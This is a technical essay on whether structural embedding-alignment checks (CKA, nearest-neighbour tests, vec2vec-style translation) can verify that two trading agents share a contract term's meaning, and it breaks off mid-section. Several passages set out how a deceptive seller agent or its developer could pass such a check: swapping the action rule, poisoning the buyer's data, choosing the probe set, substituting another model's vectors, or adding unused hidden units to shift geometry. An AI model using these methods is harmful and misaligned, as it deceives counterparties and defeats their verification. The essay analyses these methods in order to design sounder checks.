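# Whether a strategic agent could distort its embedding geometry to fake a shared meaning

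## What a structural check compares, and what faking it would mean

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a model uses to represent an input such as a word, sentence or image. Models learn these vectors during training, and inputs with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of "cat" and "kitten", which lie close together, and "truck", which lies far from both.

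Two models that learned separately will not assign the same numbers to the same input. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of a Persian cat represented by one point in the 512-dimensional space of one model and by an unrelated point in the 2,048-dimensional space of another. Because comparing the coordinates directly isn't useful, it works much better to compare the relations among the vectors. Ramidi and Scharp point out that training the same algorithm twice on the same data produces vectors for "cat" that point in two different directions, yet a simple transformation maps the first set of vectors onto the second.

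Maiorca attributes the similarity between models of different design mainly to the data and the task. Both models have to learn that cats group with dogs and apart from vehicles, whatever their architecture or random starting values. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, goes further and holds that models converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow more capable. Ramidi and Scharp accept much of the evidence for a shared arrangement but reject the conclusion that it reflects some fundamental level of reality. The arrangement might instead come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the fact that all the data originates in human surroundings on Earth. The same caution applies to contracts. Two models that arrange words alike have probably absorbed similar patterns of use,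 but this doesn't guarantee that two agents will do the same thing when one of those words appears in an agreement.

Structural alignment matches two embedding spaces by the relations among their points, with few or no known pairs. In principle, an agent could use it to test a term correspondence, the claim that a term of one agent means the same as a given term of the other. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, built by different companies, agree that payment is due when goods are "delivered". The buyer's agent takes this to mean received at the door, while the seller's agent takes it to mean handed to the carrier. They would therefore disagree about whether payment is due for a parcel that is in transit or lost on the way. Before committing, the buyer's agent requests the seller's vectors, aligns the two spaces and tests whether the seller's "delivered" maps onto its own.

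That exchange is hypothetical. In the documented uses of alignment, an engineer or an intruder holds both sets of vectors and wants to know how they correspond, and nobody has shaped the vectors to pass a check. Maiorca's thesis covers stitching (feeding one model's representations into the later layers of another), transferring control policies in reinforcement learning, and decoding brain scans. Other researchers use alignment to merge vector databases or extract information from leaked ones.

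### Aligning two spaces without a dictionary

Early work on translating words between embedding spaces relied on a dictionary. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used 5,000 known word pairs to fit a linear map from one language's space to another's. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs no dictionary. The method starts with a matrix $W$ that maps, say, English vectors into the Italian space. A discriminator network learns to tell mapped English vectors from real Italian ones, while training adjusts $W$ to make this as hard as possible. Once the discriminator can barely separate them, the two clouds of points roughly overlap.

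A refinement step follows. The method collects word pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two spaces, treats them as a dictionary, and solves what mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W \text{ orthogonal}} \lVert WX - Y\rVert_F = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

Here the columns of $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of the paired words, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best map in one calculation. Because $W$ is orthogonal, it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so it preserves every distance and angle among the English words. On an English–Italian benchmark with vocabularies of 200,000 words, the method reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

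The orthogonality constraint makes a shared meaning harder to fake. A rotation moves all the words together, so "delivered" will land in the right place only if it already stands in the right relation to the rest of the vocabulary. A more flexible translator can change those relations to produce a match, so it gives a weaker guarantee.

The 2017 method aligns rare words less reliably. Training updates their vectors less often, and they appear in different contexts in each corpus, so Conneau and colleagues gave the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words and also used frequent words to fit the refined map. A specialised contract term may well be among the words the method aligns least reliably.

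Passages of text pose a harder problem than words because two collections of passages may have none in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system called vec2vec. Each model gets an input adapter $A$, a small network that converts its vectors into a shared latent space, and an output adapter $B$ that converts them back. A network $T$, common to all the models, sits between the two adapters. To translate from model 1 to model 2, the system computes $F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$, which applies the first model's input adapter, then $T$, then the second model's output adapter.

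Training uses several penalties. Discriminators push translated vectors to be indistinguishable from real ones, both in the latent space and at the output. A reconstruction penalty keeps a vector roughly unchanged when it is mapped into the latent space and back to its own model. Cycle consistency does the same for a vector translated from model 1 to model 2 and back, which substitutes for the known pairs that the method lacks. A last term preserves the similarities between pairs of vectors during translation.

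Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million short text sequences, and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of translated vectors whose true counterpart is closer than any other candidate. With 8,192 candidates, accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 across pairs of five embedding models, on text from the same collection as the training data. Some pairs are easy to match because three of the five models build on the same underlying network, BERT, and their vectors match almost perfectly without translation. Pairs such as Granite and GTR provide stronger evidence, since their accuracy is 0.00 without translation and 0.99 with vec2vec.

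On medical records, accuracy fell for most pairs. For the translation from GTR to E5, it dropped to 0.01, even though the average cosine similarity between translated vectors and their true targets was still 0.82. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, with 1 for identical directions.) Translated vectors can therefore be fairly close to their targets on average and still almost never identify the right item.

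*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with a much simpler procedure. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and computes how similar the cluster centres are to one another within each space. It then searches for the pairing of centres that makes the two tables of similarities agree best. The method describes each text by its similarity to the paired centres, and texts with similar descriptions become provisional matches. Because a single round of clustering is noisy, the method runs 30 and pools the results. A Procrustes fit to the provisional matches gives a first map, and repeated rounds of matching and refitting improve it.

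The result is a linear map, with top-1 accuracy between 0.96 and 1.00 on the same model pairs. The largest gains over vec2vec were for E5 to GTR, which rose from 0.82 to 0.96, and GTR to E5, which rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.96 for Stella to GTR and from 0.99 to 0.98 for GTR to Stella. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, against one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec, so computing time would be unlikely to stop a trading agent from running such a check. These figures come from Natural Questions, the collection Dar also used to fit the maps, and they don't resolve the problem with medical records.

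*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) searches directly for the rotation that best lays one cloud of points over another, and judges the result by stitching two image classifiers together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the stitched model reached 72.8% accuracy with no known pairs and 73.5% when the researchers supplied all of them. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 31.2% and 34.5%. For word embeddings, however, the method often still needs known pairs. The researchers suspect that success depends on how little symmetry a space has. This is plausible because a symmetrical arrangement fits over its counterpart in more than one way, and a wrong fit can look as good as the right one.

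In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from just 15 known pairs and recovered over 90% of the true links between vectors from a Mistral model and an OpenAI model on FiQA, a benchmark of financial questions. Two trading agents could probably agree on 15 uncontroversial terms. But nobody had trained any of these models to mislead, so the accuracy figures show how often honest representations match but don't estimate how often a dishonest one would.

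### Overall scores and per-term checks

Once the buyer's agent has both sets of vectors, it can reach two quite different kinds of verdict. An overall score sums up the similarity of two whole spaces in one number. The most widely used is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors for the same $n$ terms, one term per row, after subtracting the average from each column. The linear version of CKA is then

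$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the numerator, $X^\top Y$ is (up to a constant) the cross-covariance of the two representations, a table of how strongly each dimension of one model varies with each dimension of the other. The same quantity has a more intuitive form. Write $K_{ij}$ for the inner product of the vectors for terms $i$ and $j$ in the first model, and $L_{ij}$ for the same thing in the second. The numerator equals the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs of terms, so it grows when terms that resemble each other in one model also do so in the other. The denominator divides by the size of each model's own table of similarities. This takes out differences of scale and keeps the score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a model compared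 with itself.

According to Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging a space does not change the CKA score, but stretching it in one direction generally does. Comparisons between separately trained models need roughly this tolerance.

For the buyer's purpose, though, CKA has two drawbacks. It needs the correspondence in advance, since row $i$ of both tables has to stand for the same term, so it can only grade a proposed list of pairs as a whole. And any single pair hardly counts. With 1,000 terms the numerator adds up a million products, of which "delivered" takes part in 1,999, or about 0.2%. Unless its vector is unusually long, "delivered" could sit in quite the wrong place and the score would barely register it. (Researchers have also pushed CKA up and down on purpose, which is a separate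 problem.)

A per-term check translates the seller's vector for a term such as "delivered" into the buyer's space and finds the buyer's vector with the highest cosine similarity to it. The term passes if that vector is the buyer's vector for "delivered". The share of terms on a list that pass is the precision@1, the same quantity as the top-1 accuracy in the vec2vec experiments. This average can also hide a failure that matters a great deal to the buyer. With 200 contract terms, a precision@1 of 0.99 means that two terms failed, and "delivered" could be one of them.

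Nearest neighbours have a quirk of their own. In spaces with many dimensions some points, known as hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many others, and a term can land on a hub for no reason connected with its meaning. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this by scoring a mapped source vector $Wx$ against a target vector $y$ as

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx, y) = 2\cos(Wx, y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y)$$

in which $r_T(Wx)$ is the average similarity of the mapped vector to its nearest neighbours in the target language, and $r_S(y)$ is the average for the target vector among the mapped source words. A vector in a crowded region loses points for being close to everything. A per-term check without some such correction would pass terms too easily wherever the buyer's own term happens to be a hub.

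Recent findings on what separately trained models have in common favour the per-term check. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that overall scores rise for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Even two unrelated sets of vectors have a nonzero cross-covariance. In the simplest case its expected squared size is $d_x d_y/(n-1)$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of dimensions and $n$ is the number of inputs, so wide models look similar by chance. Searching many layers for the best match inflates the score further. To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the pairing of inputs many times to find the scores that chance produces, and count only the excess.

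Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap, the extent to which two models agree on the ten closest items to each item, stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 1%. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other in small neighbourhoods, but show no comparable agreement on the overall arrangement or even on exact distances between neighbours.

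*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the emphasis on small neighbourhoods. It argues that the earlier comparison mixed up the scale of the structure with the use of distances. The researchers built a large-scale measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. Agreement on which links belong to the tree held up after the same correction and generally grew with model capacity. Similarity weakened at both scales when the researchers also required the lengths of the links to agree. Models may therefore share relations much more than they share distances.

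Chen and colleagues compared distances between the same texts in a Mistral and an OpenAI model and found a correlation above 0.8 for short distances on one benchmark, falling towards zero for long ones. This seems to conflict with Gröger and colleagues' finding of no agreement on distances, even short ones. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues compared two text encoders, both trained by contrastive learning (which pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart), while Gröger and colleagues compared images with text. Chen and colleagues report a much weaker effect for encoders trained in other ways.

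On either account, comparing near neighbours is safest. CKA adds up similarities over all pairs of terms, but most pairs in a large vocabulary are far apart, and separately trained models agree least about those. Two honest agents might therefore get a mediocre CKA and still match term by term. A buyer's agent that relied on CKA would reject good partners and could miss a bad term. However, the per-term check is easier to fake, because the seller's agent only has to give "delivered" the right neighbours and can leave the rest of the space as it is.

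### What counts as a false match

A false match is a term that passes the structural check although the agent acts on a different meaning. Two conditions must hold. In the embedding geometry, the seller's "delivered", once translated, must land nearest to the buyer's "delivered". The agents' action rules, which turn their representations into decisions, must also lead to different decisions in some situation. Here, when a parcel is on a truck, the seller's agent demands payment and the buyer's agent would withhold it.

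There is no obvious reason the two conditions could not both hold. Klabunde and colleagues note that representations that seem similar can still yield different outputs. They add that when two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, assuming that the final layer cannot account for the whole difference. That is a large assumption for a trading agent, because the seller's action rule could be ordinary software that issues an invoice when the carrier scans the parcel at pickup. The vector for "delivered" would then be normal while the behaviour followed the other meaning, without anyone having distorted the geometry.

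Both conditions can also hold by honest error. A translator may misplace a term, as vec2vec did with most medical records for some model pairs, and the term can happen to land on the wrong word's counterpart. Or the seller's developer may have trained its agent on warehouse records in which "delivered" marks the handover to the carrier. Both senses of the word appear alongside "parcel", "address" and "tracking number", so the vectors might well match without anyone having intended it. The buyer loses the same money either way, but in deception someone, or the agent itself, created or preserved the match in order to pass the check. A strategic seller would concentrate on the few terms that decide who pays and would adapt when the buyer changed the test, whereas honest errors are just as likely to affect terms with no money at stake and do not shift with the test.

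A seller could deliberately cause a false match in three ways, which require very different kinds of access.

The seller's developer could train the model so that "delivered" has the same position as in other models, while the action rule still uses the handover meaning. This requires control over training, which the developer has. An agent acting alone would have to steer its own internal vectors, which is a much stronger assumption.

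**Influencing the data.** Embeddings are learned from text, much of it from public sources. Poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model learns what the attacker wants. If the seller could place text where the buyer's developer will collect it, it could shift the buyer's embedding of "delivered" instead of its own, without access to the buyer's model. Experiments on poisoned translations suggest that this is a practical risk.

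**Choosing or substituting what it reports.** If the seller helps choose the probe set (the terms whose vectors the two sides compare), it can offer terms that match and leave out words such as "handover" or "in transit" that might expose the difference. It can also send vectors from another model. A nearest-neighbour test uses only the vectors it receives, so it can't show which model produced them or whether that model plays any part in the seller's decisions. The vector for "delivered" from an unmodified public embedding model would pass about as often as an honest seller's.

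## What theory says a geometric match implies about behaviour

An agent can pass a structural check perfectly and still act on a different meaning, and a short construction is enough to prove it. Write the seller's agent as two functions. The embedding function $f$ turns each term, and each description of a situation, into a vector. The action rule $r$ reads those vectors and decides what to do. An honest seller's agent that shares the buyer's meaning would follow the rule

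$$r\big(f(\text{delivered}), f(e)\big) = \text{demand payment} \quad \text{only if } e \text{ is receipt at the door}$$

We can leave $f$ unchanged and replace $r$ with a rule $r'$. The new rule is the same as $r$ for every term except "delivered", for which it requires payment as soon as the carrier takes the parcel.

Any score the buyer's agent computes has the form $S(F, G)$, where $F$ holds the seller's vectors for the probe set and $G$ holds the buyer's. The action rule doesn't appear in it, so swapping $r$ for $r'$ leaves CKA, every nearest neighbour and every translation unchanged, and the seller's agent passes exactly as often as an honest one would. A larger probe set doesn't help, because the seller's agent would also represent added phrases such as "parcel on a truck" honestly and only act on them differently.

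So no measure computed from embeddings alone can put a bound on how differently two agents behave. The rule $r'$ could differ on one term or reverse every decision, and the score would be the same. The construction doesn't distort the geometry, and it doesn't show how common such agents are or whether an agent could turn itself into one without its developer's help.

The main assumption is that the buyer never observes $r$, either as code or through the decisions it produces. The rule must also be able to single out "delivered", which is trivial for ordinary software that looks up the word. It is harder for a simple neural readout. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study a small network in which the two parts are separate sets of weights:

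$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

Here $W_1 x$ is the hidden representation and corresponds to $f$, while $W_2$ corresponds to $r$. They point out that changing a network's downstream layers can change its function entirely while its representations stay the same.

With a linear readout like $W_2$, though, changing how the agent treats one term can also change how it treats others. The change can be limited to "delivered" only if that term's vector is not a weighted sum of the other terms' vectors. This condition usually holds for 200 contract terms in 512 dimensions but usually fails for a vocabulary of 200,000 words. In that case, a linear rule that moved "delivered" to the handover meaning would also change what the agent does with some other words. Adding nonlinear layers to the rule largely removes this restriction.

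The buyer can partly choose where $f$ ends and $r$ begins. Comparing vectors from a later layer includes more of the agent's computation in the check, but no layer of the model will reveal a decision that separate software makes.

### What a reader could extract

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) argues that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This theorem is compatible with the construction above because the paper uses "functional similarity" in a narrower sense than behaving alike. If the theorem meant that agents with matching embeddings behave alike, the construction would have to be wrong.

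They start from the idea that information in a vector is only useful to a reader that can extract it. They fix a predictive family, which is the set of functions a reader may use, such as all linear functions. They then compare the lowest prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) that any reader in the family can reach with and without the representation. The reduction in error from having the representation is the usable information it carries about the answer. A representation might encode the answer in such a complex form that a linear reader can extract none of it, while a deeper network can recover it perfectly.

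Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the answer once a reader has the other. The two are representationally similar if neither adds information about the whole input. The paper's corollary is that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer is a fixed function of the input. This follows because two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about anything computed from it.

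A second version of the corollary covers readers of limited ability. It requires the family to be closed under composition, meaning that applying one of its functions after another gives a function that is still in the family. Rotations satisfy this, since two rotations in a row make a rotation. The proof also assumes that the same input always produces the same vector. Suppose a map $\psi$ in the family turns each seller vector $z_S$ into the corresponding buyer vector $z_B$ without loss, and let $h_B$ be the buyer's decision layer. Then

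$$h_B(\psi(z_S)) = h_B(z_B)$$

The buyer's decision layer would respond the same way to the seller's translated vectors as to its own. In either case, it would withhold payment for a parcel on a truck.

This equation doesn't include the seller's action rule. The corollary guarantees that the buyer could read the right meaning from the seller's vectors, but not that the seller's agent does so. Almudévar and Ortega state that their definition requires identical predictions only from perfect decision layers, which extract everything available, and not from arbitrary ones, so an agent with the rule $r'$ fully satisfies the corollary.

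Their experiment has the same scope. It covered 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition models with 14 architectures. For each pair, they measured how much of the variation in one layer's vectors they could reconstruct from the other's using three families of maps: rotations and reflections, the same with uniform scaling, and affine maps (any linear map plus a shift). To measure function, they stitched the first model into the second and divided the resulting accuracy by the second model's normal accuracy. For all three families, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 approached 1 as reconstruction approached 100%.

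This is good evidence that translation preserves information when the match is nearly perfect. But the researchers had trained every model honestly to recognise the same labels, so none had a decision layer that gave its vectors a different meaning. They also compared only models of the same general type (convolutional with convolutional, fully connected with fully connected) and tested no language models or transformers.

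Reconstruction scores were higher for more flexible maps, and affine maps always scored highest, so a match found by a flexible translator gives a buyer weaker evidence than one found by a rotation. Functional similarity on CIFAR-100 was also almost always at least as high across 20 broad groups of classes as across the 100 individual classes. Two agents could likewise agree that "delivered" concerns shipping while only one of them represents the difference between handover and receipt. To test the contract term, the probe set would have to include situations where goods have been handed over but not yet received.

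### When the match is only approximate

Real translations lose information, so the buyer also needs to know how quickly the guarantee weakens. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, derive a bound for stitching based on kernel alignment, the score that becomes CKA once the vectors have been centred. Suppose a linear map feeds the seller's representation into the buyer's later layers. Their bound is equivalent to

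$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitched}}} \le \sqrt{R_B} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde{A}}$$

where $R_B$ is the mean squared error of the buyer's own model on the task and $R_{\text{stitched}}$ is the error of the combined model. The quantity $\tilde{A}$ is the average squared error that remains after the best linear prediction of the buyer's vectors from the seller's, and it shrinks as alignment improves. The Lipschitz constant $\kappa$ limits how sharply the output of the buyer's later layers can change when a vector moves slightly.

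An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the bound depends on $\kappa$. Suppose the buyer's model has an error of 0.04 and $\tilde{A}$ is 0.01. With $\kappa = 1$, the stitched error is at most $(0.2 + 0.1)^2 = 0.09$. With $\kappa = 10$, the bound rises to 1.44, which is useless for a decision coded as 0 for "withhold" and 1 for "demand", because the squared error can't exceed 1 anyway. Contract rules tend to be steep because they have to switch from withholding to demanding payment between two situations that may well have similar vectors, so even a small misalignment can put a case on the wrong side of the switch.

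The fixed layers in the bound are the buyer's, so the bound, like the usable-information corollary, describes what happens when the buyer's rule is applied to the seller's vectors. Stitching reveals even less if the decision layers are linear. Insulla and colleagues prove that the stitched error then equals the lowest error any linear layer could reach on the seller's representation, so it no longer depends on the buyer's representation.

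A second theorem in the paper comes closer to behaviour, since it limits the difference between the lowest errors that two families of complete models can reach on a shared task. It holds only if the first family's later layers are flexible enough to imitate the second's. But a strategic seller isn't trying to minimise error on the buyer's task, so its actual error can be far above the lowest possible.

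Averaging causes a separate problem for single terms. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA has an exact interpretation in terms of readers. Choose a target value for every term on the list, and fit the best linear readout of those targets from each model, with a penalty on large weights. If $z$ is the list of targets, the agreement between the two readouts is, up to a constant,

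$$z^\top K L z$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the two models' tables of inner products. Averaging over many uncorrelated targets gives the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs, which is the numerator of CKA. The score is therefore the average agreement of the best linear readers, over a whole range of tasks.

The buyer cares about one task, and agreement on that task can be low even when the average is high. For the least favourable choice of targets, agreement equals the smallest eigenvalue of $\tfrac{1}{2}(KL + LK)$. For a readout that only has to pick out "delivered", $z$ has a 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere, so agreement is the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ along that term's row. The buyer could compute this sum and would learn more about "delivered" from it than from the overall score. Harvey and colleagues also consider the Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after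 the best rotation. They find that a small distance implies that the best readouts are close on average, but the converse doesn't always hold.

Even so, the seller remains free to choose its rule. Harvey and colleagues ask what similar geometry implies about similar functions and answer, "Potentially, not very much". They treat the accuracy of a linear readout as an imperfect stand-in for function, reasoning that later layers can easily use whatever a linear reader can extract. That assumption is reasonable for a brain or an ordinary network, but poor for a seller that profits from using the information differently.

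### Honest agents that fail the check

Whether two agents can behave alike when their geometry doesn't match determines what the buyer should conclude from a failed match. Braun and colleagues could describe every set of weights that solves a given task in their small linear network, and there are a great many. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, since the two changes cancel. But unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, it generally changes the distances and angles among the hidden vectors.

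Braun and colleagues distinguish between task-agnostic and task-specific solutions. In a task-agnostic solution, the table of similarities among the hidden vectors depends on which of the many possible weights the network has. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. In a task-specific solution, the training data alone determine the table. This happens when the network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest possible hidden vectors and readout weights. The two kinds of task-specific solution have different tables, so even two such networks that compute the same function may not match perfectly.

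The researchers then let networks drift at random among their possible solutions and tested how well one network's hidden vectors could predict another's. Pairs with the same function scored slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions, but the type of solution mattered more. A task-agnostic network could predict a task-specific one quite well even when their functions differed, while a task-specific network predicted a task-agnostic one poorly even when their functions were the same. A buyer that ran this test would sometimes accept an agent whose meaning differed from its own and reject one whose meaning matched.

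So why do separately trained models match as often as they do? Braun and colleagues tested three possible pressures towards task-specific solutions. Good performance on new data doesn't require them, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. Robustness to noise in the weights does. When small random errors disturb both layers, the expected loss grows with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

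where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and only task-specific solutions minimise this sum. Ordinary training by gradient descent may favour small solutions of this kind, which would explain why honest models usually resemble each other. An honest agent whose developer trained it in an unusual way, for example from large starting weights, would have less reason to match. For such an agent, a failed check may reflect its training method and say little about what it means by "delivered".

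The full analysis applies only to two-layer linear networks, but the freedom it describes also exists in nonlinear ones. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

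A dishonest seller could use the same freedom. Adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero preserves a network's function exactly. These units respond to the input, so they contribute to the layer's vectors, but nothing downstream uses them. Suppose the seller's agent has learned the handover meaning and its geometry reveals this. With enough extra units, and large enough responses, its developer could move "delivered" to where the buyer expects it without changing any of the agent's decisions. This is an inference from the mathematics of Braun and colleagues, who used such units to study robustness and didn't attempt any deception. Unlike the swap of $r$ for $r'$, adding these units would truly distort the geometry. Networks with added units lost accuracy faster under noise in their weights, but the buyer could detect this only if it could disturb the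 seller's weights.

### Similar outputs from different representations

Language models allow a more precise statement, because they turn their last representation into probabilities in a standard way. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

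Here $x$ is the input, such as the text so far, and $f(x)$ is its embedding in the last layer. The vector $g(y)$ is the "unembedding" of a possible output $y$, such as the next word. This setup covers GPT-type models and many image classifiers.

Earlier work had shown that these models are identifiable up to an invertible linear map. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, and their embeddings and unembeddings use all the available dimensions, such a map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. This result is reassuring for two honest agents with identical behaviour, but the map may stretch the space, so a check that allows only rotations could still fail them.

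Separately trained models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when they agree only approximately. They measure the gap between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each output by its probability and is zero when the two distributions are equal. They start with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length $\rho$ and point in different directions. They then construct a second model by shuffling which output has which direction and moving the embeddings to match, so both models still choose the same output for every input. As $\rho$ grows, each model puts nearly all its probability on that output, so the probabilities of the remaining outputs hardly affect the divergence.

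In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two sets of embeddings perfectly, never rose above 0.001. Two agents could therefore give almost identical answers even though no linear map can match their embeddings.

The evidence from trained models is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier twice on CIFAR-10. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. In one model the cluster for "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in the other between "automobile" and "horse". However, the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not close even though their losses were. The representations also had only two dimensions for ten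 classes, which leaves little room to place each cluster beside all its natural neighbours. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Mismatches that involve no deception are therefore probably less common among large models, although the theorem doesn't exclude them.

A follow-up paper identifies what kind of agreement would be enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the model converts them into probabilities. Close logits do guarantee that a linear map approximately relates the embeddings, because logits also register differences among very unlikely outputs. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee close logits by itself, but it does limit the distance between them if every output has at least some minimum probability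 $\tau$ in both models:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the divergence is at least 23 million. Even with a divergence of 0.0001, the bound on the squared logit distance would be about 2,300, which guarantees practically nothing.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimising KL divergence. In the 2026 experiments with images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions yet lose attributes that a linear reader could find in the teacher. Students trained to match logits preserved these attributes better. The seller's agent might therefore fail a linear check even if it were honest and distilled from the buyer's own model.

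### When a match is evidence about conduct

The buyer can infer something about what the seller's agent will do from a match only if the vectors come from the model that makes the agent's decisions, and those decisions depend on the vectors the buyer compared. A separate instruction telling the agent to treat "delivered" as handover would break that dependence. The match must also hold in situations where the competing meanings differ, and be close enough for the decision at stake. The buyer also needs some knowledge of the rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

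The identifiability theorem shows how strong the evidence becomes if the buyer can inspect the rule. In the form that Nielsen and colleagues give in 2026, it works in both directions. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the embeddings of the two models, and let $\tilde g$ and $\tilde g'$ be their unembeddings, measured relative to the unembedding of one fixed output. If the same matrix $A$ gives $f(x) = Af'(x)$ and $\tilde g(y) = A^{-\top}\tilde g'(y)$, then

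$$f(x)^\top \tilde g(y) = f'(x)^\top A^\top A^{-\top}\tilde g'(y) = f'(x)^\top \tilde g'(y)$$

and the two models assign the same probability to every output. The unembeddings play the part of $r$ here, so a seller that kept $f$ and changed only its unembeddings could no longer pass. The theorem requires the two models to have the same possible outputs and the same number of dimensions. It also concerns the last-layer embedding of the whole input, contract and situation included, so a match between two word vectors for "delivered" falls well short of it. And it still assumes that the agent carries out what its model puts out.

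A buyer without access to the rule can treat a match only as statistical evidence, and its strength depends on how many sellers are strategic. Suppose, using invented figures, that sellers with the buyer's meaning pass 95% of the time, and sellers who hold another meaning but aren't trying to deceive pass 20% of the time. A pass is 4.75 times as likely from a seller with the right meaning. If half of the sellers with another meaning use the construction with $r'$ and also pass 95% of the time, the pass rate for that group rises to 57.5%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. If all of them use it, the ratio is 1, and neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about the seller's meaning, because both groups pass 95% of the time. The ratio falls in the same way for any pass rates at which honest sellers with the right meaning pass more often than honest sellers with the wrong one.

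## Experiments that separate similarity scores from behaviour

A false match combines a high similarity score with behaviour that the buyer would reject. This is possible in theory, but most experiments on similarity scores have tested the easier question of whether the score can change while the behaviour stays the same. These experiments still help the buyer's agent by showing which differences between two spaces affect the score and which barely change it.

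### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a simple transformation. Take a set $X$ of centred vectors, keep a subset $S$ in place, and move all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original set and the altered copy approaches

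$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The first factor depends only on $\rho$, the share of vectors that stay in place. In the second, $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of those vectors, and the denominator is the average squared length of all the vectors in $X$. The last factor contains the participation ratio $D$, an estimate of how many dimensions the vectors effectively occupy. In $D$, $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, where the components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. $D$ ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one component, to the full number of dimensions, when the vectors vary equally in every direction.

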